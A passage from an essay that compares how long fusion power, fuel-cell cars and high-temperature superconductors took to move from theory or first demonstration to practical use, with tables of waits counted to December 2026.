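In August 2026, NIF was still the only machine to have passed a gain of 1, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company expected its SPARC tokamak, in Massachusetts, to be the next. It planned to start operating SPARC "in coming months", beginning with low-power plasmas and working up to a gain above 1. SPARC is much smaller than ITER, but its magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which can make a far stronger field.

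Shankland works for the company, so he has reason to sound confident, but his arguments can be checked. SPARC's design calls for a gain of more than 10, which leaves a wide margin if the plasma performs badly. According to the company's chief scientist, outside experts who reviewed the early design doubted only whether anyone could build the magnets. The company tested its first large prototype magnet in 2021 and has since tested 13 of the main production magnets, with nearly identical results. It can also try for a gain above 1 without the high-confinement mode by running the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla. By the three tests for a blueprint, this design is much more complete than any that existed in 1976. But it is a blueprint only for a gain above 1. The company's power station, ARC, will also need a blanket and materials that SPARC won't test for long periods.

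Investors have been willing to fund Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which raised another $1 billion towards a commercial plant in July 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*).

Other private companies are further back or have only begun to build. The Canadian firm General Fusion, which compresses a magnetised plasma, announced in October 2026 that it had heated a plasma past 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). In its best earlier test with explosives, the ions warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts, because heat escaped faster than the compression could add it. Passing 1 keV is progress, but it is only about a fifteenth of the temperature in the worked example above. Pacific Fusion broke ground in August 2026 on a research campus in Albuquerque, New Mexico, for a high-yield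 machine. NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has signed an agreement to collaborate with it.

### The waits

Fusion power is an unfinished case, so the last column of the table gives only minimum waits, counted to December 2026.

| Starting event | Date | Wait to first gain above 1 (NIF, 2022) | Wait to electricity on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor designs | 1939 | 83 years | 87 years or more |
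| US programme begins | 1951 | 71 years | 75 years or more |
| Lawson's criterion | 1955 | 67 years | 71 years or more |
| Soviet tokamak results | 1968 | 54 years | 58 years or more |
| ERDA's plan | 1976 | 46 years | 50 years or more |

The 2022 result came from a laser, but the 1968 results and the 1976 plan were about tokamaks. No tokamak has yet passed a gain of 1, at least 58 years after T-3. SPARC could do so soon. Supplying electricity to a grid will take ARC or one of its rivals, and nobody has built any of them.

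## Why did working fuel-cell cars not lead to widespread use?

Fusion companies are still trying to build a first power station, but carmakers had a working fuel-cell vehicle by 1966, when General Motors (GM) drove a van on hydrogen. Toyota has sold a fuel-cell saloon, the Mirai, since December 2014, but few people have bought fuel-cell cars. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* puts their worldwide sales in 2025 at just over 7,000. Sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, passed 20 million that year, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*.

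### How a fuel cell makes electricity

A fuel cell combines hydrogen and oxygen without burning them. In a modern car, hydrogen flows to one side of a thin plastic membrane, where a platinum catalyst splits each atom into a proton and an electron. The membrane lets the protons through but blocks the electrons, which instead flow through an outside circuit and drive the motor. On the far side, more platinum helps the protons and electrons join with oxygen from the air to make water. The remaining layers spread the gases over the catalyst, carry the water away and conduct current from one cell to the next (US Department of Energy, *Hydrogen and Fuel Cell Technologies Office Multi-Year Program Plan*, 2024).

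If all the energy of the reaction became electricity, each cell would give about 1.25 volts. The rest turns into heat, so:

efficiency = cell voltage ÷ 1.25

At full power, a good cell produces about 0.66 volts, which corresponds to an efficiency of just over 50%. Builders stack cells to get a useful voltage, and 300 in series give about 200 volts. Cells are more efficient at low power, and the Mirai's system reaches its peak efficiency of 64% at less than a tenth of full power.

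### From Grove's cell to the Mirai

The Welsh-born scientist William Grove made the first fuel cell in 1839. GM's *Retro Rides* (2025) credits the British engineer Francis Thomas Bacon with the first practical one in 1932, but Bacon only began his work around then and did not show a five-kilowatt unit until 1959. NASA used his design in the Apollo spacecraft because batteries of the time could not store enough energy for a trip to the Moon.

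GM started looking at electric and fuel-cell vehicles in 1964 and eventually put more than 200 engineers on the project. In 1966 they spent ten months fitting a fuel cell into a delivery van, the Electrovan. It weighed 7,100 pounds, including 3,900 for the power plant and electric drive. It carried supercooled hydrogen and oxygen and 47 gallons of caustic potassium hydroxide, leaving room for two people. GM estimated its range at 150 miles. Starting it took about three hours. During testing, a hydrogen tank outside the van exploded and threw debris a quarter of a mile, and GM never took the van onto public roads.

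GM's Electrovan worked, and its builders knew what was wrong with it. Edward Cole, a GM executive, said at the launch that the size, weight and cost of the power source would have to be "radically improved". The platinum alone cost as much as a fleet of ordinary vans, and an owner would have had nowhere to refuel. Marks and Rishavy (1967) concluded in *Electrovan* that many major problems remained but that the rate of progress was encouraging.

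Replacing the caustic liquid with a membrane made the system much smaller. In 1994 Daimler-Benz showed NECAR 1, a van whose fuel-cell equipment filled the load space, and by 1999 it had fitted a complete system into a small hatchback. Several carmakers then announced launch dates that they missed. The US Department of Energy later checked the performance of more than 200 demonstration cars from five manufacturers.

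The first Mirai's stack, the block of cells that makes the electricity, produced 114 kilowatts and weighed 56 kilograms. Hydrogen storage also improved, and the current model carries 5.6 kilograms and has an official American range of 647 kilometres (about 400 miles).

### Targets and results

In a report to Congress, the US Department of Energy (2003) named cost and durability as the main technical barriers to selling fuel cells. *DOE Releases Long-Term Hydrogen Plan* (Shepard, 2004) reports that the department's Hydrogen Posture Plan of March 2004 set milestones leading to a decision by industry in 2015 on whether to commercialise. In 2008 GAO, Congress's auditor, identified other large tasks. Cars had to store enough hydrogen to travel 300 miles, hydrogen delivery had to become cheaper, and the country needed a supply network that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

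By the three tests, this was a blueprint for an affordable fuel-cell car, because engineers knew the effect, had a configuration that already ran, and could measure how much improvement they still needed. Kleen and Padgett (2021) give the department's record of progress in *Durability-Adjusted Fuel Cell System Cost*. Their costs are in 2016 dollars and assume a factory making 100,000 systems a year. The last column adds the cost of keeping each system running for 8,000 hours, or about 240,000 miles at the department's assumed average speed.

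| Year | Cost per kilowatt when new | Stack life (hours) | Cost per kilowatt over 8,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $165 | 2,000 | $481 |
| 2010 | $82 | 2,730 | $175 |
| 2015 | $59 | 3,880 | $99 |
| 2020 | $52 | 8,000 (modelled) | $76 |
| Final target | $30 | 8,000 | $30 |

The costs fell a long way, but the table makes the technology look better than it was. Kleen and Padgett say stack life rose up to 2016 because longer driving records justified higher projections, not because the stacks got better. The 8,000 hours for 2020 come from a model in which the stack is built 23% larger than necessary to allow for wear. The best fleet on the road had reached about 4,100 hours.

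No one had built a factory of the assumed size either. The US Department of Energy's *Fuel Cell Technologies Office Accomplishments and Progress* gives a 2014 cost of $55 per kilowatt at high volume but about $280 at low volume. For an 80-kilowatt car, that comes to $4,400 at high volume and about $22,400 at low volume. Carmakers could not sell enough cars to reach the lower cost unless the cost was already close to it.

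The department first aimed for $30 per kilowatt by 2015, then $40 by 2020, then $40 by 2025, and kept $30 as an "ultimate" target without a date. It made some other targets harder. In 2020 modern systems delivered an estimated 860 watts per kilogram, well above the target of 650, so the department raised it to 900. Padgett and Kleen (2020), in *Automotive Fuel Cell Targets and Status*, explain that combustion engines and other rivals kept improving. They also warn that no single system had achieved all the results they list.

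The clearest success has been in reducing platinum use. The 2020 design needs about 15 grams over the car's life, half as much as the 2016 design. At the department's assumed price of $1,500 an ounce, that much platinum costs a little over $700.

### Sales and filling stations

Fuel-cell vehicle sales in 2025 were 45% higher than in 2024, after three years of decline, but nearly all the growth came from South Korea, where Hyundai had released a new version of its Nexo. Europe, Japan and North America together registered fewer than 1,400 fuel-cell vehicles, according to SNE Research figures reported by EVMagz. Chinese buyers bought five cars. Hyundai had sold a total of 50,262 fuel-cell vehicles in South Korea by October, according to *Hyundai Leads the Charge in Hydrogen Vehicle Sales in South Korea* (Linders, 2026). The Korean government is spending about $390 million in 2026 to support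 some 8,000 more, including 1,800 buses, or nearly $49,000 per vehicle.

The IEA counted just over 1,300 hydrogen filling stations worldwide at the end of 2025. Other counts differ. *Milestone reached* (2025), a press release from the tracking service H2stations.org, reported about 1,160 a year earlier. China and South Korea are adding stations, while Europe and the United States are losing them.

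California has tried hardest to solve the problem of whether drivers or stations should come first. By September 2025 it had put $174 million into stations for cars, or about $12,000 for each of the 14,128 fuel-cell cars registered there. Dwedari and Acharya (2025), in *Joint Agency Staff Report on Assembly Bill 126*, calculate that the network could fuel twice that many cars, even with its stations available only about 60% of the time. But registrations fell that year for the first time. The California Air Resources Board's *2025 Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment* (2025) describes a cycle in which high pump prices led people to drive less, stations sold less fuel, and operators had to keep prices high to cover their costs.

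California's experience shows that paying for stations was not enough. Drivers still needed a working station nearby, which spare capacity across the state did not guarantee. The state had 50 stations open in August 2025, against a goal of 200 for that year. A hydrogen shortage that began in February 2026 put nearly 60% of them out of action. By December, 37 public stations were left in the continental United States, all in California, according to *Toyota Mirai нового модельного года* (Сечнев, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine Autoreview. Toyota sold 212 Mirais in the country in the first nine months of 2026, with $15,000 of fuel included in the price.

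Honda stopped making its Clarity fuel-cell car in August 2021, and in January 2026 Honda and GM decided to close their joint fuel-cell production in the United States. Other carmakers still plan new models for 2028, including a fuel-cell X5 from BMW and a hydrogen version of Toyota's Hilux pickup. But *Toyota's hydrogen pickup beats its electric one on every number* (Popa, 2026) reports that the network of hydrogen stations the Hilux would use has gained one station in three years. *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?* (Heptinstall, 2026) explains that Toyota is also keeping the Mirai for 2027, mainly for the data it provides for commercial vehicles.

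### Why batteries won the car market

In 1966 GM's engineers preferred fuel cells because they promised more range than batteries. The engineers were right at the time, since GM's battery car of that year could go 80 miles at most. But battery cars waste less energy, an advantage that no later improvement in fuel cells could remove. A battery car stores electricity directly, whereas running a car on hydrogen made from renewable power requires turning electricity into hydrogen and back again. The percentages below, from Agora Energiewende's *Individual and overall efficiencies for cars with different vehicle drive technologies*, show how much energy remains after each step.

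| Step | Battery car | Fuel-cell car |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 95% | 95% |
| Splitting water to make hydrogen | – | 70% |
| Compressing and moving the hydrogen | – | 80% |
| Charging and using the battery | 90% | – |
| Fuel cell | – | 60% |
| Electric motor | 85% | 85% |
| Mechanical parts | 95% | 95% |
| Share reaching the wheels | 69% | 26% |

If a car needs 15 kilowatt-hours at the wheels to travel 100 kilometres, a battery car draws about 22 from the power station and a fuel-cell car about 58. The power lines, motor and mechanical parts are the same for both, so the gap comes entirely from the other steps, which preserve 90% of the energy in the battery car and 70% × 80% × 60%, or 34%, in the fuel-cell car. Even a perfect fuel cell would raise the 34% only to 56%, so the Department of Energy could have met every one of its fuel-cell targets without closing the gap.

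The Paul Scherrer Institute's *What kind of juice?* puts the efficiency of battery cars at 60% and that of fuel-cell cars at 25%, while *Mobility from Renewable Electricity* uses market data and finds battery cars only twice as efficient. The lower efficiency makes each mile in a fuel-cell car more expensive, which drivers will accept only if they get some other benefit. Inefficiency alone would not have ruled hydrogen out, since petrol cars waste most of their fuel and still sell.

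For years, fuel-cell cars had more range than battery cars and could refuel in a few minutes. But battery makers cut the price of a pack by about 90% between 2010 and 2025, and carmakers used the cheaper cells to give battery cars longer range and faster charging. Plötz (2022), in *Hydrogen technology is unlikely to play a major role*, argued that these advances could soon make fuel-cell vehicles superfluous. Grube and Sander (2025), in *Deployment of Fuel Cell Vehicles in Road Transport*, also blame the slowdown in fuel-cell vehicles mainly on the success of battery vehicles. Their employer, the Jülich research centre in Germany, develops fuel cells, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate that success.

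### The case for lorries and buses

Supporters of fuel cells now mostly concede that batteries are better for small cars. Charlie Freese, who led GM's fuel-cell business, said in 2025 that batteries suit small vehicles but reduce a large truck's payload by 20% to 24%. He added that long-haul trucks run almost continuously with several shifts of drivers, leaving little time for charging. The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies for Improving Light-Duty Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2021) also recommends fuel cells for delivery and municipal fleets, which can avoid California's problem by sharing one filling station. American warehouses already run tens of thousands of fuel-cell forklifts this way, with help from tax credits.

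The argument is sound about weight and time, but sales have not supported it so far. More than 95% of the world's 35,000 or so fuel-cell trucks are in China, which had more than 25 times as many battery trucks as fuel-cell trucks in 2025. The IEA (2025) attributes China's adoption of fuel-cell trucks to government policy, because they cost more to own than battery trucks. Worldwide sales of fuel-cell trucks fell 55% to about 530 in the first half of 2026, compared with 158,000 for battery trucks, according to BloombergNEF figures in *Global Fuel-Cell Truck Sales Plunge 55% as Battery-Electric Trucks Surge* (Bergenson, 2026). Some of that fall is probably due to timing, since SNE Research had warned that Chinese buyers rushed to meet a deadline at the end of 2025.

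Fuel-cell buses have done a little better, with the world's fleet doubling in three years to 15,000. The IEA thinks fuel cells may have an advantage on long coach routes that need quick refuelling and constant heating. But Aberdeen, Liverpool and Dijon have all abandoned hydrogen buses, mostly because of unreliable stations or suppliers. Toyota is still investing in fuel cells for heavy vehicles, and in July 2026 it agreed to buy a third of Cellcentric, the fuel-cell venture of Daimler Truck and Volvo (Vimal (2026), in *Toyota takes one-third stake in fuel cell JV Cellcentric*).

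### The waits

The waits in the last column are minimums, counted up to December 2026, because fuel-cell cars have not reached practical use. Korean sales depend on subsidies, and sales elsewhere are tiny.

| Starting event | Date | Wait to first demonstration (Electrovan, 1966) | Wait to a car on general sale (Mirai, 2014) | Wait to practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove's cell | 1839 | 127 years | 175 years | 187 years or more |
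| Bacon's work | 1932 | 34 years | 82 years | 94 years or more |
| Electrovan | 1966 | – | 48 years | 60 years or more |
| Hydrogen Posture Plan | 2004 | – | 10 years | 22 years or more |

Falling sales outside South Korea suggest that fuel-cell cars are not merely slow to spread, since sales of a slow-spreading product should still rise each year. A long wait after a first demonstration is normal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that hardware usually takes decades to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and the Mirai has been on sale for only 12 years.

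The 2004 plan was a better guide to building a fuel-cell car than to whether people would buy one. Engineers following it got a car on sale within about ten years, with most of the listed faults much reduced. Whether people would buy the car depended on the price and range of battery cars, which the engineers could not control or add to their list of tasks. Bacon's fuel cell went into practical use on the Apollo spacecraft, where batteries could not do the job, within about ten years of his 1959 demonstration.

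## What did theory and trial and error each contribute to high-temperature superconductors?

Factories sell copper-oxide superconductors by the kilometre, although physicists still disagree about why they work. This is nearly the opposite of the fuel cell's history, in which engineers understood how the device worked long before carmakers could sell one. A superconductor is a material that carries electric current with no resistance below its critical temperature. It also expels magnetic fields, and physicists want evidence of this before they accept a new material as a superconductor. They give critical temperatures in kelvin (K), a scale that starts at absolute zero (−273°C). Liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 K, and room temperature is about 295 K.

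Physicists found the copper oxides mainly by trying things. They have found a newer group, the hydrogen-rich compounds, with much more help from calculation.

### A theory that explained but could not predict

The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury cooled to 4.2 K. Over the next six decades physicists tested one metal and alloy after another, and the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.3 K a year, reaching about 23 K in 1973 in a compound of niobium and germanium.

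In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how these metals superconduct. An electron moving through a metal pulls the nearby atoms slightly towards it, and this disturbance attracts a second electron. The two form a pair, and pairs can move through the metal without losing energy. When the attraction is weak, their theory, known as BCS, gives:

critical temperature ≈ 1.13 × vibration temperature × e^(−1 ÷ coupling)

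The vibration temperature measures how fast the atoms can vibrate, and is higher for lighter atoms. The coupling measures how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons. A metal with a vibration temperature of 300 K and a coupling of 0.30 should superconduct below about 12 K. Underestimating the coupling by a sixth, as 0.25, would halve the prediction to 6 K.

In the 1960s nobody could calculate the coupling from scratch. A fuller version of the theory fitted every known superconductor, but physicists had to work out the coupling from measurements on the material itself (Flores-Livas, Boeri and colleagues, 2019, *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure*). They could describe a superconductor once somebody had found it, but could not predict whether a new compound would be a good one. In 1966 Ted Geballe, who had just found a superconductor with a record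 critical temperature of 20 K, complained that there was "no theory whatsoever" for high critical temperatures. Flores-Livas and colleagues think he was unfair to BCS, but they agree that the lack of a predictive theory was probably the main obstacle to the search.

Theorists made one general prediction. In 1972 Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson argued that BCS superconductors could not work above about 25 K, because a crystal with a stronger attraction between its electrons would become unstable. BCS theory itself sets no such limit, and Flores-Livas and colleagues say the idea harmed the field for decades. The limit looked sound for a long time because the record stayed just below 25 K until 1986. The first clear exception was magnesium diboride, a compound chemists had known since the 1950s, which Japanese experimenters found in 2001 to superconduct at 39 K.

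### How Bednorz and Müller found the copper oxides

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked on oxides at IBM's laboratory near Zurich and had no part in the race for higher temperatures. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), they recall that an outsider looking at the stalled temperature record would naturally conclude that alloys had reached their limit. A few oxides also superconducted, two of them at 13 K, which was surprisingly high for materials with so few mobile electrons and suggested strong coupling.

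Bednorz and Müller had a theoretical idea about where to look. In some oxides, a nickel, iron or copper ion distorts the cage of oxygen atoms around it, which is called the Jahn-Teller effect. They supposed that an electron that carried such a distortion with it would interact strongly with the crystal, so they looked for conducting oxides that contained these ions.

In 1983 Bednorz and Müller began with an oxide of lanthanum and nickel. They replaced some of the nickel with aluminium, and the material gradually stopped behaving like a metal. Replacing some of the lanthanum with the smaller yttrium had much the same result. When they replaced some of the nickel with copper, the material stayed metallic down to 4 K but did not superconduct. By 1985 they were wondering whether the superconductor they were looking for existed.

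Late that year Bednorz read a paper by three French chemists about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper, which interested them as a catalyst. He made some within a day, but put off measuring it because of a visit by IBM's research director and a long holiday. In January 1986 he cooled a sample and saw its resistance fall by half at 11 K. After two weeks of changing the recipe, the drop began at 35 K.

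The compound Bednorz had meant to make does not superconduct, but his wet-chemical method produced a mixture containing a layered copper oxide that does. He and Müller call this "a stroke of luck". The title of their paper began with "Possible", and they did not show that the material expelled magnetic fields until a new instrument was ready in September. Audiences were sceptical until a Tokyo group confirmed the result in November.

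Ching-Wu Chu's group in Houston then put the material under pressure and raised its critical temperature to almost 50 K. This suggested that replacing lanthanum with a smaller atom might have the same effect. Early in 1987 Chu and colleagues tried yttrium and got about 92 K, well above the boiling point of nitrogen. Again the superconductor was not quite what they had set out to make, since its crystal structure differed from that of the lanthanum compound. By 1993 chemists had reached 133 K with an oxide containing mercury. The record had risen 19 K in the 62 years to 1973, and it rose about 110 K in the seven years after Bednorz's first measurement.

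The Jahn-Teller idea led Bednorz and Müller to conducting oxides and then to copper, when most of their colleagues were still testing alloys. But they could not calculate a critical temperature for any candidate, and physicists have never established that the Jahn-Teller effect causes superconductivity in these materials. McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, reports new evidence that two quantum states compete inside the copper oxides. This suggests that one of them, the pseudogap, may not help superconductivity as some theorists had supposed. By the three tests for a blueprint, Bednorz and Müller had a guess at the effect, no specified configuration, and no way to measure how far they had to go. Their work was therefore search-driven, though the guess had made the search much smaller.

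Others could have discovered superconductivity in copper oxides sooner. Chemists in Bordeaux were studying layered copper oxides as possible catalysts in 1973, and a Russian group was doing the same in 1979. The French chemists whose paper Bednorz read had measured their compound's conductivity only down to −100°C, about 140 degrees too warm to detect superconductivity.

### Hydrogen compounds, where calculation came first

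Müller had first come across the idea of superconductivity near 100 K in calculations about hydrogen. He considered packing hydrogen into an oxide but decided he could not fit in enough. Hydrogen is promising under the BCS formula because the lightest atoms vibrate fastest. In 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft proposed that hydrogen, if squeezed until it became a metal, would superconduct at a high temperature. This takes about 400 gigapascals (GPa), or four million atmospheres, more than the pressure at the centre of the Earth. In 2004 he suggested using hydrides, compounds in which another element has already pressed the hydrogen atoms together, so less outside pressure is needed.

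By then physicists could calculate the coupling. For the 53 elements that superconduct, Flores-Livas and colleagues report that calculated critical temperatures are usually within 20% of the measured ones. Theorists also needed to know which crystal would form under pressure, so they wrote programs to search for it. One kind starts with random arrangements of atoms, lets each settle into its nearest low-energy form, keeps the best and combines them into a new generation, repeating this until the best arrangement has not changed for many generations. This is still trial and error, but each trial takes computer time instead of months of work with a diamond press.

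In early 2014, Li, Hao and colleagues applied such a search to hydrogen sulphide in *The metallization and superconductivity of dense hydrogen sulfide*. The calculation indicated that the compound would not break up into sulphur and hydrogen under pressure, contrary to what chemists had expected, and that it would superconduct at about 80 K at 160 GPa. Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz, Germany, tested this because the gas was pure and easy to get. Within a month they measured superconductivity at about 60 K, roughly as predicted.

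Then the critical temperature climbed to 150 K, which no one had predicted. Eremets gives a first-person account in the review by Flores-Livas and colleagues, which he co-wrote. He did not publish at first, because the field had seen so many doubtful claims, and spent about eight months finding out what was happening. Samples that he warmed to room temperature under pressure had critical temperatures of almost 200 K. He guessed that the hydrogen sulphide had turned into a compound with more hydrogen. While he was writing this up, in November 2014, another group of theorists published a calculation for such a compound, H₃S, with a critical temperature of 191 to 204 K at 200 GPa. Eremets posted his result three weeks later. *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures* (Drozdov, Eremets and colleagues, 2015) added the magnetic measurements.

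Most accounts describe a prediction of 200 K followed by its confirmation, but Eremets says about 90% of later publications get the order wrong. Theory led him to the right gas, but he found the record compound by accident. He also thinks the close match between his result and the November calculation was partly luck, because the theorists had used an approximation that later proved inaccurate for this material.

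Lanthanum hydride is a better example of a prediction that preceded the experiments. In 2017 theorists calculated that LaH₁₀, in which each lanthanum atom sits inside a cage of 32 hydrogen atoms, would superconduct at 274 to 286 K at 210 GPa, according to CDAC, an American centre for high-pressure research. In August 2018 Somayazulu, Ahart and colleagues reported in *Evidence for superconductivity above 260 K in lanthanum superhydride at megabar pressures* that the material's resistance fell sharply at 260 K. That December, after dozens of experiments, Eremets's group released *Superconductivity at 250 K in lanthanum hydride under high pressures*, which appeared in a journal in 2019.

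| Compound | Prediction | Measurement | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulphide, H₂S | early 2014: 80 K at 160 GPa | 2014: about 60 K at 170 GPa | months |
| H₃S | November 2014: 191–204 K at 200 GPa | 2014: about 190 K; 2015: 203 K at 155 GPa | none: experiment came first |
| Lanthanum hydride, LaH₁₀ | 2017: 274–286 K at 210 GPa | 2018: 260 K at 190 GPa and 250 K at about 170 GPa | 1 to 2 years |
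| Calcium hydride, CaH₆ | 2012: 220–235 K at 150 GPa | 2022: 210 K at 160 GPa | 10 years |

Calcium hydride shows that even when a prediction is good, it can take a decade for someone to make the compound. By the end of 2019 theorists had predicted superconducting hydrides for 61 elements, and experimenters had measured one for only seven. Those measurements agree well with theory, but experimenters choose the compounds that look easiest to make, so the agreement does not show that the predictions for the other 54 elements are accurate.

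### Disputed and retracted results

Magnetism is hard to measure in a hydride sample, which is thinner than a hair and sits between two diamonds, because the diamonds' holder produces a much larger magnetic signal than the sample does. Somayazulu and colleagues had only resistance measurements in 2018 and called magnetic ones "crucial". A few physicists, most persistently Jorge Hirsch of the University of California, San Diego, doubt that any hydride superconducts, and *Absence of magnetic evidence for superconductivity in hydrides under high pressure* (2021) sets out their main objection. Defenders replied with *High-temperature superconductivity in hydrides* (2022). The case for H₃S seems strong, because several groups have reproduced its superconductivity and replacing the hydrogen with heavier deuterium lowers the critical temperature, as BCS theory requires.

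Claims of superconductivity at room temperature have fared much worse. In 2020 Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and colleagues reported 288 K in a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen at 267 GPa. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022 over the way they had processed the magnetic data. In 2023 the group reported 294 K in a lutetium hydride at only 1 GPa, and *Nature* retracted that paper too, at the request of most of the co-authors. Theory was useful as a warning, since theorists had looked for a carbon-sulphur-hydrogen structure that would explain the first claim and failed to find one. But theory can't be the only check, because nobody had predicted Eremets's 150 K either.

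In the latest claim, unlike the retracted ones, the calculation came before the experiment. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) describes a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen that the same group had proposed from a computer search. Other laboratories will need to examine the claim as closely as they have examined H₃S.

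### From a ceramic to a wire

In 1987 physicists expected the copper oxides to transform electrical engineering quickly. The materials took about twenty years to become useful conductors, for reasons that had little to do with critical temperature.

Coils and cables need kilometres of conductor that can bend. Niobium-titanium, the usual material for superconducting magnets, is a ductile metal that factories draw into wire much as they draw copper. Copper oxides are ceramics, which snap when bent.

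The ceramics' internal structure was a harder problem. A ceramic consists of many small crystals, or grains, lying at random angles. Current flows easily inside a grain but passes poorly to a neighbour that points another way. Bednorz and Müller had already mentioned weak links inside the material in their lecture. In 1988 an IBM group joined pairs of crystals at known angles and found that a misalignment of around ten degrees cut the current roughly tenfold. Engineers then knew they had to line up billions of grains to within a few degrees over the whole length of a wire.

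The first successful wire used a copper oxide containing bismuth, whose flat grains line up when rolled. Manufacturers packed the powder into silver tubes, then drew and rolled them. Silver lets through the oxygen that the ceramic needs, but it made the wire expensive. At 77 K, even a modest magnetic field ruined the wire's performance.

The yttrium compound and its relatives perform far better in magnetic fields, but rolling does not align their grains. In the 1990s Japanese and American laboratories found ways to coat a flexible metal tape with a layer of aligned crystals, on which the superconductor grows in the same alignment. The superconducting film is a micrometre or two thick, about a hundredth of the tape's thickness, so it can bend with the metal without cracking, even though the material is brittle. Companies needed roughly another decade to make the tape in lengths of hundreds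 of metres, because a single defect can spoil the whole piece.

Price then became the main obstacle. For much of the 2010s, tape cost a few hundred dollars for each metre able to carry 1,000 amps at 77 K, while power cable developers thought it had to cost about $50 to compete with copper. High prices and low sales reinforced each other, as they had with fuel cells. Demand from fusion companies, which want the tape for strong magnets, partly broke this cycle. The large prototype magnet that Commonwealth Fusion Systems and MIT tested in 2021 contained 267 kilometres of tape.

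That magnet ran at 20 K, far below the boiling point of nitrogen, because the tape carries much more current in a strong field at lower temperatures. Its builders chose copper oxides mainly for the strong fields they withstand. In their lecture, Bednorz and Müller quote an estimate of 64 tesla for an early sample, more than twice what the older magnet materials withstand. The property that has mattered most for magnets was therefore known within a year of the discovery, although the headlines were about cooling with nitrogen.

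The Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, was an early large user of high-temperature superconductors. More than a thousand of its connections carry current into the cold magnets through bismuth tape, which lets in less heat than copper would. In 2017 the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory in Florida used yttrium-type tape in a magnet that reached 32 tesla, a field that older superconductors cannot produce.

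### Records and computer searches in 2026

The record critical temperature at normal pressure stood at 133 K from 1993 until 2026. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reports raising it to 151 K with the same mercury compound that had set it. Physicists had known since 1994 that squeezing this compound raises its critical temperature, to as much as 164 K. The team, which includes Chu, squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across, cooled them to 4.2 K and released the pressure suddenly. The crystals kept most of the gain. One sample's critical temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after it warmed to room temperature, so the improved state is fragile. Another sample showed a sign of superconductivity at 172 K that the team could not reproduce. The team found by experiment that the crystals could keep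 most of the gain, and for now attributes this to strain or defects in them.

The nickel oxides, which Bednorz and Müller had tried first, also turned out to superconduct. In 2023 physicists in China found one that superconducts at about 80 K under pressure, and by August 2026 a team at Sun Yat-sen University had reached 100.5 K, according to 朱 (2026), *镍氧化物超导转变温度突破100 K*, in the newspaper China Science Daily. The team replaced most of the lanthanum with neodymium, a smaller atom, much as Chu had done with yttrium.

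Machine learning has also begun to find new superconductors. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) announced two in June, and ECOticias' *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost* (2026) reports that their atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at the corners. Neither superconducts at a higher temperature than the mercury compound. Faster searches of this kind could help a great deal with materials that BCS theory describes. For copper and nickel oxides, a program has to learn from measured examples, because nobody has a theory that would let it calculate the right answer.

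### What theory shortened

In the table, the first demonstration is superconductivity above 77 K for the copper oxides (1987) and at 203 K for the hydrides (2015). Practical use of the copper oxides is dated from the collider's start in 2008. Hydrides have no practical use yet, so their waits are measured to December 2026 and are minimums.

| Starting event | Date | Wait to first demonstration | Wait to practical use |
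|---|---|---|---|
| Copper oxides: BCS theory | 1957 | 30 years | 51 years |
| Copper oxides: chemists study layered forms | 1973 | 14 years | 35 years |
| Copper oxides: Bednorz and Müller begin | 1983 | 4 years | 25 years |
| Hydrides: Ashcroft's metallic hydrogen | 1968 | 47 years | 58 years or more |
| Hydrides: Ashcroft's proposal to use compounds | 2004 | 11 years | 22 years or more |
| Hydrides: calculation for hydrogen sulphide | 2014 | 1 year | 12 years or more |

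Calculation helped researchers choose what to test more quickly. Before 2014 nobody had studied hydrogen sulphide above 100 GPa, and within a year of the first calculation Eremets had measured a record superconducting temperature in it. Theory did much less to shorten the 47 years after Ashcroft's idea, during which physicists were waiting for better diamond presses and for computers able to identify particular compounds from his argument.

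Theory has not brought hydrides any closer to use either. The known high-temperature ones need more than 100 GPa, and experimenters make them in samples smaller than a hundred-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, as *Superconducting Lithium Hydride in a Chemical Capacitor Setup* points out. Theorists are now looking for hydrides that would work at lower pressure. The BCS formula doesn't predict whether a material will remain stable outside the press, bend round a coil or cost less than copper. Those questions took up most of the time between Bednorz's first sample and a working magnet.

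## Did having a blueprint predict a shorter wait?

Calculation sped up the search for hydrogen-rich superconductors, while the copper-oxide superconductors were discovered without it. Single cases like these can support almost any view of blueprints, so this section combines eleven: the five main cases, the hydrogen bomb and five shorter ones. For each year of waiting, technologies with a blueprint reached a first demonstration nearly four times as often as those without. This ratio is rough, ranging from below two to about ten depending on which designs count as blueprints, and the quickest cases also had other advantages.

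### Five shorter cases

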